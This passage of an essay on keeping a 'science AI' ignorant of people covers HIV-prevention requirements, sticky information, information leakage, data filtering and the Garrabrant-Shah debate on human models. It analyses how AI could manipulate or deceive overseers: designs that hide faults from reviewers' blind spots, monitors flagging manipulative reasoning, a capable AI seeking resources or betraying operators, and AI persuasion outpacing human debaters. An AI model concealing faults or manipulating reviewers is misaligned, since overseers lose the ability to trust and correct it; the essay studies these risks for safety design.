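Even a statistical model that combined the interview, the questionnaire and the pill count did little better than chance at predicting the blood test. If the drug protected 90 per cent of the women who had taken any pills that week, and nobody else, infections would fall by only about 28 per cent (0.31 × 0.9). This estimate is generous, because one pill a week is not enough for protection.

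Drexler's chat-and-sketch bot would have asked these women about their pills, and most would have said they were taking them. K had to come from a laboratory. This seriously limits any requirement writer that relies on conversation, however fluent it is.

With the blood tests in hand, the formula might look like this:

- **R:** People at risk of HIV stay protected month after month.
- **K:** Many of them will not take a pill every day, but most will come to a clinic twice a year.
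- **S:** One injection keeps enough of the drug in the body for 26 weeks.

A product cannot make someone swallow a pill, just as it cannot make someone insert a coin, but it can control the release of a drug from under the skin. A chemist could work on S without knowing about the VOICE trial, or why women joined it but didn't take the pills.

Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead Sciences, meets this specification. The reconstruction illustrates the formula and is not a history of the drug, which Gilead first sold to treat people whose HIV resisted other medicines. *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir or Daily F/TAF for HIV Prevention in Cisgender Women* (Bekker, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes PURPOSE 1, a Gilead-funded trial of the drug for prevention in South Africa and Uganda. The trial compared lenacapavir with two daily pills, the established F/TDF and the newer F/TAF. Every participant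 received both injections and pills, some of them placebos, so that no participant knew her group. *FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir*, a review of the drug, gives the results of the main analysis.

| Group | Participants | Infections | Infections per 100 person-years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir every 26 weeks | 2,134 | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.19) |
| Daily F/TAF | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 (1.44 to 2.76) |
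| Daily F/TDF | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 (0.96 to 2.74) |
| Background rate among women screened for the trial | 8,094 | – | 2.41 (1.82 to 3.19) |

Adherence to both pills was low, and the ranges for the pill groups overlap the range for the background rate. About 69 per cent of the lenacapavir group had injection-site reactions, compared with 35 per cent of those who had placebo injections, but only four women stopped because of them.

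The injection still requires people to act, though much less often than a pill does. A later analysis found two infections in the lenacapavir group, according to *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (2025). One of the women had stopped the injections, and the drug in her body was falling below the protective level. Participants also had check-ups at least every 13 weeks after the first few months, so the trial was an easy test of whether women will come back twice a year. Kiwanuka, Malahleha and colleagues (2026), in *Zero HIV Acquisitions With Twice‐Yearly Subcutaneous Lenacapavir for PrEP*, report no infections in a further 52 weeks during which participants knew what they were receiving. Orkin, Ghosn and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Persistence on Twice‐Yearly Lenacapavir Versus Daily F/TDF for PrEP*, found that people in Britain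 and France were more likely to stay on the injections than on daily pills.

K varies between populations. *Synthesis of protective oral PrEP adherence levels in cisgender women* gives the share of blood samples with no detectable drug in five trials of daily pills. The share was 19 per cent in Partners PrEP and TDF2, 44 per cent in HPTN 084, 64 per cent in FEM-PrEP and 71 per cent in VOICE. A pill with the same chemistry, designed to the same requirement, can therefore work well in one population and fail in another. The VOICE figure may exaggerate the problem, since participants had to take two tablets a day and knew that either or both might be placebos. Somebody has to decide which figure applies to a product's intended users, and the science AI can't do that from the chemistry.

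### Target product profiles

In medicine, a document called a target product profile already provides many of the requirements. It lists the properties that a new drug, vaccine or diagnostic test should have, often before anyone knows what substance could have them. It usually covers who will receive the product and how often, how well it must work, which side effects are tolerable, how it must be stored and sometimes what it may cost. Companies write profiles to guide their own research. The World Health Organization (WHO) and other public bodies publish them to tell developers what health services need.

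In 2009, donors launched a $1.5 billion scheme that promised to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if the vaccines met a WHO profile. A vaccine had to cover strains responsible for at least 60 per cent of invasive disease in the target region, require no more than three doses in a child's first year, and last at least 24 months at 2 to 8°C. The dose limit fitted the visits parents already made for other infant vaccines, and the temperature suited the refrigerators clinics already had. A vaccine developer could work towards these figures without studying parents or clinics.

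Many profiles give a minimum and a preferred value for each property. A profile for HIV prevention might set a minimum of one month of protection per dose and a preferred value of six. This range gives the designer room to trade one property against another, which partly solves the problem of setting requirements before anyone knows what is possible. But it doesn't specify how much extra soreness a longer-lasting injection is worth, so a person still has to choose between designs that fall within the limits.

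A profile might include a line such as "acceptable to young women", but this is not a specification by Jackson and Zave's rules, because nobody can test it on a vial. If the line stays in, the science AI has to work out what young women accept, so it again needs knowledge of people. The requirement writer should replace the line with physical limits, perhaps on injection volume and needle width.

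Finding those limits also takes research. *Stated product formulation preferences for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among women* describes interviews in which former VOICE participants chose which of eight product forms they would use and explained why. The researchers selected women whose drug levels during the trial had been high, inconsistent or undetectable, so they also heard from women who had not taken the drugs. However, the women were still only saying what they would do, and earlier statements about pill-taking had been badly wrong.

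### Knowledge that is costly to move

A profile works when what the designer needs to know fits in a few lines. Penda's staff had to spend months watching and adjusting before much of what they learned about their clinics could be put that briefly. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the standard account of such knowledge in a 1994 paper on "sticky information". He defined the stickiness of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular recipient can use. Information may be sticky because there is a lot of it, because people hold it as a skill they can't put into words, or because the recipient lacks the background to understand it.

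So the requirement writer may never have all of K on paper, which would leave gaps in the deduction from S and K to R that nobody can see. The clinic's staff could say how long power cuts last, but they might not mention that the door stands open for ten minutes on vaccination days, because they have never thought of it as a fact about refrigerators.

Information about solutions is sticky too. A requirement writer who knows everything about pill-taking but no pharmacology might never ask for a six-month injection, because they would not think it possible. Von Hippel expected that when users and manufacturers each hold sticky information, work on the problem would move back and forth between them, or they would divide the problem so that each part needs only one side's knowledge.

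Toolkits are his method for dividing it. The manufacturer supplies tools with which users finish the design themselves, so they don't have to explain all their needs to the manufacturer. His best-known example is custom computer chips. Manufacturers' engineers used to design these from customers' descriptions, which often led to misunderstandings and expensive revisions. In the early 1980s the American company LSI Logic began giving customers software to design the circuits themselves. The software incorporated the rules of chip manufacture, so customers could concentrate on what their circuits should do. Von Hippel and his colleague Ralph Katz later argued that a good toolkit lets users try a design, see how it performs and correct it. It should also use language they know, offer a library of standard parts and produce designs the manufacturer can make without changes.

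A science-only AI could design a toolkit instead of a finished product. For the clinic, it might keep the insulated shell and cooling system fixed and let staff arrange the racks, packs and door alarm. The adjustable alert threshold in Penda's software is a small version of the same idea. The AI could use physical tests to rule out bad combinations in advance, such as racks that block airflow and freeze the vaccines beside the wall.

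Toolkits don't work for every product, because some things can't be adjusted by users. Patients cannot adjust a molecule at home, for example. Whoever decides which features to leave adjustable must already have some idea of how users differ, and someone who knows what nurses understand has to write the labels and instructions. A toolkit suits a product whose settings are easy to change and undo, but not one in which a single bad choice does lasting harm.

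### Questions that nobody asks

Even a user who can describe every need may overlook a danger. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). A person asks a future language model for a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, and the person shares the plans online. But the generator could also easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered correctly if anyone had asked about this, but nobody did, and the plans cannot be withdrawn.

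Wentworth argues that powerful AI is valuable mainly for problems too complicated for people to handle. People are least likely to know what could go wrong on those problems, so a system is not safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. He concludes that the more complex the problems an AI can solve, the more it needs its own model of what people want. If he is right, having someone else write the requirements is not enough, because the specification will omit requirements nobody thought of, and an AI that has no model of people will not detect the omissions.

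Shah replied in the comments that no tool is safe in every circumstance, and that it is more useful to ask how likely harm is and what would reduce it. He suspected that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen and took more care. Programmers use tools that find their errors, and large companies delegate checks to specialists. People could keep using such methods with help from AI. Shah accepted that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the work of keeping designs safe, but thought this might not be necessary until well after advanced AI arrives.

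They disagreed partly about arithmetic. Wentworth compared a danger that the designer removes to a single roll of a die, and a danger left to users to a new roll at every use. With an invented risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Shah hoped that the rolls would become exponentially rarer. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long people wait. If it halves only every ten years, the total rises to about 18 per cent. Shah's position therefore depends on the risk falling quickly as well as steadily.

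His historical evidence also fits some dangers better than others. Accident rates fell largely because engineers studied accidents and changed the next design. A published method for making a bomb at home might cause its damage before anyone could learn from it.

But Wentworth's example does not fully support his conclusion either. Whether a generator can become a bomb is a question of nuclear physics, so a science-only AI could answer it without modelling anyone, as long as somebody asked. A requirement writer could attach the same questions to every task, such as how much energy the device can release at once, what poisons it could give off and whether its parts would help to make a weapon. Wentworth thinks it is much better for designers to ask the right questions once than for every user to ask them every time.

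A fixed list will miss dangers that nobody has imagined. The writer could instead tell the AI to report every important consequence of a design, but any design has countless consequences, so the AI would need some idea of which ones people consider important. A crude idea would be enough for many physical dangers, because facts about what burns, poisons or crushes a human body belong to the least worrying level of human model. It would be harder to flag designs that change how people live without physically harming anyone, such as one that makes it cheap to watch everyone in a city. The AI would need to know what people value, which is much closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out.

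Other comments on the post suggest putting the safeguard elsewhere. One treats the scenario as a misuse problem and proposes controlling who can use the model and for what. Another proposes that the system keep talking to the user until it has good reason to believe the user understands what the design would mean for society. If a separate assistant dealt with users, it would have to hold that conversation, which would require knowing enough physics to explain the danger and enough about people to tell whether the user had understood it.

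### Requirements that appear late

Users mention some requirements only when they see a design. Suppose the clinic's staff look at the drawing of their new refrigerator and remark that they take the ice packs with them when they vaccinate children in nearby villages. The refrigerator would then have no reserve of cold on those days. The staff had no reason to mention taking the packs until they saw that the packs kept the vaccines cold.

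Mistakes of this kind are common, at least in software. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Waterloo, attributes 50 to 60 per cent of software defects to the requirements, 15 to 30 per cent to design and 10 to 20 per cent to programming. Some of the requirements defects occur because the writer misunderstood a situation, and others because the writer left one out. If these shares are roughly right, an AI that never made a mistake in design or programming would still leave at least half of the defects. The shares could be quite different for refrigerators or drugs.

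Drexler expected repeated rounds, and his specification explainer is partly meant to support them. He noted that human engineering departments also pass tasks and trial solutions back and forth. A round is quick if users can react to a drawing or a simulation, but it takes far longer if the missing fact appears only in use, as Jackson warned can happen when a system changes people's habits. VOICE, for example, enrolled its first participants in 2009, and the interviews about other forms of the product did not finish until March 2014.

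The science AI also learns something about its users from every correction. If a revised specification requires removable ice packs and a second reserve that stays in the cabinet, the AI can reasonably infer that somebody regularly carries the packs away.

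## How much does the science AI learn about people from requirements and feedback?

A science AI can infer a little about how one clinic works from a specification that asks for removable ice packs. Over many projects it would receive thousands of such clues, along with its users' choices among designs and their reasons for rejecting some of them. Information theory can be used to add up how much all of this reveals about people, although the resulting figures are easy to misread.

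### Counting bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so three bits are enough to pick out one possibility from eight. Mutual information is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another on average. For leakage,

mutual information = uncertainty about people before the messages − uncertainty about people after them

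The messages are everything that users or their assistant send to the AI. If the messages have nothing to do with people, the difference is zero.

Suppose the AI offers a clinic eight refrigerators and a nurse picks one. The choice reveals at most 3 bits about the nurse, because log₂ 8 = 3. Thirty such rounds reveal at most 90 bits. Suppose the AI also receives a 5,000-word requirements document, and each word carries about 10 bits, as if the writer had picked it from about a thousand equally likely words. The document then carries about 50,000 bits.

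| What reaches the science AI | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| One choice among eight designs | 3 bits |
| Thirty such choices | 90 bits |
| Five numbers, each with about 100 possible values | 33 bits |
| A requirements document of 5,000 words | 50,000 bits |

The document can carry more than 500 times as much information as the thirty choices. Developers who restrict feedback but provide a long brief in ordinary prose are therefore limiting the smaller source of information. A formal specification carries much less than such a brief. The table includes the clinic's refrigerator because its specification consisted of five numbers (two temperature limits, the hours without power, the temperature of the room and the weight).

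All these figures are upper limits, because much of a requirements document concerns machinery rather than people, and an AI learns less from a choice it can predict. If the AI was already 90 per cent sure which refrigerator the nurse would pick, and thought the other seven equally likely, the choice reveals only about 0.75 bits on average. A low bit count can therefore mean that the AI already knew a great deal about the nurse.

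### What a hint is worth

A few bits can also pick out a lot of knowledge that the system already holds. There are about eight billion people, and log₂ of eight billion is about 33, so 33 bits, as many as it takes to describe the refrigerator, can single out one living person. To learn anything about that person from those bits, the system must already have a list of everyone, with the relevant facts about each.

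Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite a finding that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans. In one of their own tests, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent correctly named 226 of them from summaries of their posts, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. The agent could search the web, so it did not need its own list of names. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their real names are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

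General knowledge about people can serve the same purpose as the list. An AI that has read about lifting injuries and rural clinics could guess from a weight limit of 25 kilograms that one nurse has to move the refrigerator alone, while an AI that has studied only physics and materials would learn only the limit itself.

Current language models are of the well-read kind. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that they can infer personal attributes from what people write online. According to Lermen and colleagues, the models rely on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but use them at far lower cost.

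A recent experiment comes close to testing the link between a human-facing assistant and a science AI. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, gave an assistant invented records about a user, including three that pointed to one sensitive fact such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message, for instance about a hotel booking. A separate language model read only the message and the reply, and guessed the fact. These are the results when the assistant had instructions to protect the user's privacy:

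| Assistant | Reply named the fact | Reader inferred the fact within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Huang and colleagues counted a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. For the inferred facts, they subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the records contained no such fact. One clue was a request for a small refrigerator for medicine, but the assistant could have asked whether the room had one without mentioning medicine.

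A science-only AI would presumably guess worse than the reader in this experiment, which was a general-purpose model that knew a lot about illness and hotels. But the test was too easy in another respect, because it covered only facts that the assistant did not need to pass on. A careful requirement writer could learn to leave those out, but would still have to include the weight limit, even though it is a clue about the nurse.

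Language models also estimate who is writing to them without being asked to. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that they could predict users' demographic traits from a model's internal activity using probes, which are simple programs trained to make such predictions. Garg (2026) re-examined this work in *How High Is 0.6?* and found that the wording of the conversations alone predicted the traits almost as well. Garg also cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem implying that a model's internal state can't contain more information about a user than its input does. This suggests that developers should worry first about what the text they give a model reveals about users, since a capable model will probably detect it.

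In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered these estimates as well as reading them. In three models of seven or eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), they compressed the model's estimate of its user into 128 numbers. Editing those numbers in one of the models switched its answer about a chosen trait in 78 per cent of tests, compared with 13 per cent for random changes of the same size. The edits were imprecise, and answers about other traits also switched 37 per cent of the time. In one illustration, lowering the user's estimated income led to cheaper travel suggestions. The method measures a model's estimate of the user, which may be wrong.

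Developers could use the same technique to check whether a science AI, given a specification, forms an estimate of who wrote it. But they would have to decide which traits to look for. Holmov and colleagues chose 13, and a system could model its users in ways that none of those traits capture.

### Filtering people out of the training data

If prior knowledge determines how useful a hint is, developers could try to keep that knowledge out of the AI. The best evidence that this can work concerns a single technical subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that knew little about the parts of biology most relevant to weapons. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set and 9 per cent in a smaller set for the final stage.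 In a milder version, a second program kept harmless documents in the final-stage set that the term list alone would have removed. Filtering needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the missing subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also did not readily relearn the subject during up to 10,000 steps of extra training on it. However, the models were fairly small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and standard tests could have missed some side effects of removing so much text.

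The filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put one into the prompt. A science AI that had learned nothing about nurses during training could likewise use any facts about them in its requirements document. The researchers found a method that stopped models from using such passages, but a science AI has to use its requirements. Supplying facts only when a task needs them may even be an advantage. In biology, for example, a company could give trusted users a database of the missing knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

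Information about people is harder to filter out than a single technical subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their method suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, whereas information about people is in nearly everything people write. A paper on corrosion shows which objections its authors expected, an instruction manual shows which mistakes users make, and a bug report contains somebody's complaint. No list of forbidden terms would catch all this, and a filter strict enough to catch it would leave very little text.

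Removing individual words from training data instead of whole documents saves more of the useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used this method to remove medical content. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about the level of chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model could match their performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, a factor of about 30 instead of 7,000, and damaged knowledge of biology more for the same loss of medical knowledge.

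But a model can learn from small amounts of incidental information. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. So a model that reads millions of edited pages about engineering very likely learns something about engineers.

It may be more practical to start with very little and add to it than to start with the web and remove information about people. Drexler's audited courses for a nearly empty learner work this way. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in virtual worlds that a program generates by rule. They think this is much less likely to produce human models than training on text and video made by people. With either method, developers would still have to judge what the AI could infer from its training, which Drexler conceded can be very hard.

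### Clues in the surroundings

Even data that contains no human writing can reveal what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated room that has a fragile vase in the middle. Alice, who has been walking around in the room, asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase. The vase is still intact, although Alice could easily have knocked it over, so the robot infers that she probably wanted to keep it and avoids it.

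For each guess about what Alice cares about, the robot's program simulates the routes she might have taken and works out how likely they were to leave the room as it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the convenient routes go through the vase. The vase then survives every trip if Alice cares about it, and half of them on average if she doesn't. Each trip that leaves the vase intact doubles the odds that she cares, so ten such trips multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

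The program could also infer tasks. In another simulation, the robot received no instructions and found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and started picking more. A simpler program that only avoided changing its surroundings protected the vase without inferring anything about Alice, but it left the apples on the trees.

Shah and colleagues also built a case in which their method failed. Alice's route went nowhere near the vase, so the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from finding it intact, and broke it on the way to the door. A robot can therefore infer people's preferences from objects only where those people had a chance to act differently.

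These were toy worlds, and Shah and colleagues gave the program a list of features to consider and complete knowledge of how each world worked. They explain that without knowing how the world works, a program can hardly tell what people did from what would have happened anyway. A science AI would have much of this knowledge. It could work out from physics and chemistry that a steel bridge left alone would rust, and infer from fresh paint that somebody wants the bridge to last. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced some of the given knowledge with learned models and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of somebody performing it.

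Both programs started from the assumption that somebody with preferences had been at work. A science AI without this idea would have to infer it, and might not. But drawings of old products contain thousands of choices that physics alone can't explain, such as a row of identical handles at the same height, and a system that searches hard for explanations might arrive at this one.

### Rejecting designs until one passes

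Feedback can also shape an AI that learns nothing about its reviewers, because repeated rejection and debugging favour designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, to distinguish it from the AI's own search for a good design.

Suppose one version of an AI places welds behind panels because this improves airflow. Some of the welds are weak, but the reviewers never look behind panels, so they reject this version less often than the others. The reviewers thus keep a design habit that hides bad welds, although neither they nor the AI intended to hide anything.

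A rough count supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside an AI that models its reviewers. Keeping the best of 30 designs applies log₂ 30, or about 5, bits of selection. An AI with a model of its reviewers could score a million candidates before showing the reviewers anything, then submit the best one, which applies about 20 bits of selection to each design submitted. But nobody has measured the two pressures in a real engineering project.

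Trying again does not by itself make a pass worthless. In the invented example about regulators, a design that passed an independent review was good 67 per cent of the time. If every new attempt is as likely to be good as the first, the figure is still 67 per cent for whichever attempt passes first. It is a different matter if the AI can't produce a good design at all. Each bad design had a 5 per cent chance of passing that review, so the chance that at least one of 30 passes is

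1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The value of a pass also falls if developers repair only the faults that reviewers notice, because the faults reviewers miss then make up a growing share of those that remain.

Debugging can also give the AI a lot of information about people. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, but a note explaining it might run to a page, and a developer might rewrite part of the AI's training course in response. Developers could limit this information by turning reviewers' objections into physical tests before passing them on. For example, "The door opens under a load of 50 newtons" contains less about the reviewer than "I would never trust that door".

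### Restarting the AI and keeping its designs

Drexler's second remedy, restarting each copy from a fixed state, prevents information from building up across tasks. If thirty clinics each order a refrigerator, thirty identical copies each see one specification, and none can compare the clinics. Drexler added that developers could compress a specialist again after its training, leaving a system that performs its task but can no longer learn. He also noted that a fixed starting state makes a system more consistent and easier to debug, so engineers might want it anyway.

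The saved state has to predate any contact with users, because it may hold information about them even if it contains no readable words. Some language models maintain an internal state as they process text. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program given numbers from this state, but not the text, estimated the ages of 300 authors in a synthetic collection with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median.

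Restarting also doesn't limit the size of a single message. A copy that receives the 5,000-word document still receives up to 50,000 bits. If the requirement writer adds a paragraph after every round of complaints, the tenth version contains the history that the restart was supposed to erase.

The largest gap may be one Drexler left deliberately. Under what he called a more relaxed policy, his system would keep a lasting catalogue of designs that later copies could consult. He described this as a narrow form of learning, because the catalogue would grow into provisional rules for when to use each design.

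Whether the catalogue reopens the channel depends on what it contains. Suppose it holds 1,000 refrigerators, each of which users chose from a set of eight. Those choices could carry up to 3,000 bits of information about users, which would remain after the AI was restarted. If most of the cabinets weigh just under 25 kilograms, and nothing in physics favours that weight, a new copy of the AI can infer that something outside physics sets the limit. Like Alice's room, a catalogue of accepted designs reflects people's preferences. An AI that could work out why users accepted each design could also use the catalogue to learn how to get new designs accepted.

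Drexler's version is safer than this because his curator selects designs for novelty and performance, not for whether users liked them. Drexler also suggested storing each design in a compact form with adjustable dimensions, mainly to make it more widely useful. An entry for a cabinet with ice in the lid and adjustable dimensions contains less information about a particular clinic than a drawing of a 24.8-kilogram cabinet. Developers could go further and store all eight candidates without recording which one the nurse picked, so that her choice would add nothing to the catalogue.

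The catalogue would still contain some information about users' specifications, since every design in it was made to meet somebody's requirements. Developers could dilute this information by adding designs for conditions that no user has asked about, such as a refrigerator for a room at 70°C, but that would probably also make the catalogue less helpful for designing the next clinic's refrigerator.

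## Does the split between a superhuman scientist and a weak social assistant hold?

Some information about people will probably reach a science AI whatever its developers do. Whether this matters depends on how much a system can know about people before it can manipulate them. The split also requires a human-facing assistant that stays weak enough to be safe but can explain designs that no human engineer could have produced. Garrabrant and Shah debated the danger of human models in a conversation published in 2021.

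### A line or a scale

By then Garrabrant had changed his main reason for avoiding human models. The 2019 post warned that a small mistake could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. In 2021 he put more weight on what overseers can see when they inspect an AI's internal workings. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of serious effort, they might be able to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people. But he saw no hope that they could distinguish an AI that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. He therefore wanted overseers to forbid all thinking about people, which would give them a clear rule to enforce.

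Manipulation is harder to detect when a task requires more thought about people, as an invented example shows. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the AI thinks about people, and one step in every 10,000 is manipulative. In 10,000 steps on a physics problem, perhaps ten others involve innocent thoughts about people, so overseers have to check 11 alarms to find the manipulative step. On a task that requires constant thought about users, 2,000 others might, so overseers have to check 2,001. They could avoid this by setting the monitor to react only to manipulation, but Garrabrant thinks they can't distinguish manipulation from innocent thought about people.

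Shah preferred to think of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that an AI's place on the scale depends mainly on what developers ask it to do. A physics AI can end up learning little about people even if people supervise its training, whereas a sales AI will learn a lot about them however it is trained.

Garrabrant persuaded Shah to add a qualification. Developers can judge a physics AI by its results, which need not reveal much about people, but if they also correct its reasoning, the corrections carry information about how people think. Shah guessed, with a number he admitted making up, that such corrections might multiply a physics AI's information about people by ten, but might add only 1 per cent to a sales AI's.

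The two men also compared the dangers of guiding an AI's reasoning with those of leaving it unguided. Without guidance, developers may need something like artificial evolution to find reasoning that works, and the result could be alien and hard to understand. An AI that people do guide learns about them. Garrabrant wasn't sure which was worse and wanted researchers to keep working on both approaches, especially on avoiding human models, which few people were studying. Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

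Shah agreed that ignorance of people probably makes a science AI safer while it is only somewhat more capable than humans, because it can't successfully betray people without modelling them. He expected this protection to fail in a vastly more capable system. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek resources, which would lead it to study the world and the people in it. It could learn about people quickly, and nothing in its training would have taught it to act on their behalf. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on ignorance forever either. He hoped a science AI could produce technology that made safer methods practical.

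### Where adoptable design falls

Neither discussed adoption, but their arguments can apply to it. Suppose a clinic asks for a refrigerator that meets five physical limits. The AI has no reason to think about nurses, so Garrabrant's line stays clear and the task is close to 0 on Shah's scale. If the clinic instead asks for a refrigerator that nurses will like, thinking about nurses becomes a legitimate part of the work, so the line disappears and the task moves some way towards sales on Shah's scale. On either view, a requirement writer makes the science AI safer by changing the task.

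Shah and Garrabrant would probably disagree about what to do when the specification leaves out something users need. Shah could accept an AI that knows a little more about users if people oversee it well, but Garrabrant's line rules out even that.

Shah had argued before the conversation that keeping an AI ignorant of people would limit its usefulness, because the most useful systems will be those that correctly interpret the most bits of information about what people want. This objection is stronger for some products than for others. Designing a new jet fuel requires little information about people, and engineers have already written most of it into a standard. Designing a kitchen or a school timetable requires far more, and much of it has never been written down.

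A ban on thinking about people might also be too narrow. A transit designer could describe passengers as "units" that choose the quickest route and avoid crowded vehicles. An AI that worked out how to steer these units would have learned something about steering passengers, even if it didn't know what a passenger was. After the conversation, an audience member similarly worried that an AI with a general understanding of goal-directed agents might attack its operators without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found such an AI frightening, though less so than one that models people. Shah thought a ban on human models should probably cover reasoning about agents too.

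### What manipulation needs

Knowledge of human bodies and senses could help a system injure someone or make a crack too fine for an inspector to see, but it is little help in changing anyone's mind. Knowledge of how people perform tasks, such as which warnings they miss and how soon their attention drifts, is somewhat more dangerous because a system could use it to hide a fault or act when nobody is likely to notice. This knowledge makes concealment easier even before the system has any model of what people want.

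*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasion mostly doesn't require a detailed picture of the person being persuaded. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In some conversations the model had the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some of these it also had details such as age, gender and party. Using this personal information increased the average persuasive effect by only 0.43 points, and no form of personalization added more than one point.

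Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Some strategies based on psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions.

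In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare in advance. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. The people in the conversations mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

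The AI also did better when money was involved. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. A conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These results count against the split, because a large supply of facts persuaded people most, and a science AI would have one. Even with no information about a clinic's staff, it could overwhelm them with claims about a new refrigerator that they couldn't check. However, all the models in these experiments were trained on human writing, which gave them a lot of general information about how people argue. Adding details about an individual made the models only slightly more persuasive, but the experiments didn't test how persuasive an AI would be without that general information.

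Political opinions and small donations also differ from engineering decisions. A reviewer with a week and a laboratory may be much harder to mislead than a paid volunteer in a 14-minute chat. In the 2026 study, the AI's average effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. But an official who signs an approval may have no reason to revisit it once the effect has faded.

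An assistant can be weak in general and still be good at persuasion if it has a model of what people accept. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the program picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of an eight-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with or ahead of a version of the much larger GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

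The danger seems to grow most at the level of choice and acceptance, when a system is scored on acceptance and can talk to people. Personal details added little in the two studies, but that doesn't show that models of a particular judge are harmless. Knowing a voter's age and party is very different from knowing that an inspector never looks behind panels, and neither study tested whether an AI could use an expert's blind spots to hide a fault.

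Developers could cap the length and speed of the assistant's messages and avoid training it on whether users said yes. This would limit the assistant without making it ignorant. However, people who talked to the slower AI felt they had learned less, which may be a serious drawback in an assistant whose job is to explain a complicated design.

### An assistant that has to understand the design

A fairly simple assistant might turn a clinic's wishes into five numerical requirements. Its job is harder when the science AI replies that no refrigerator meets all five and offers several compromises, because the assistant then has to work out which differences between them matter to the staff and explain those differences.

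How hard this is depends on the novelty of the design. Suppose a design differs from familiar products in k ways that affect its users. The assistant has to consider each difference, and also each pair of differences, because two harmless changes can cause trouble together:

things to consider = k + k(k − 1)/2

One difference gives one thing to consider, five give 15, and 20 give 210. The formula leaves out combinations of three or more differences, and many pairs will not interact. But the formula suggests that the assistant's work can grow faster than the novelty of the design.

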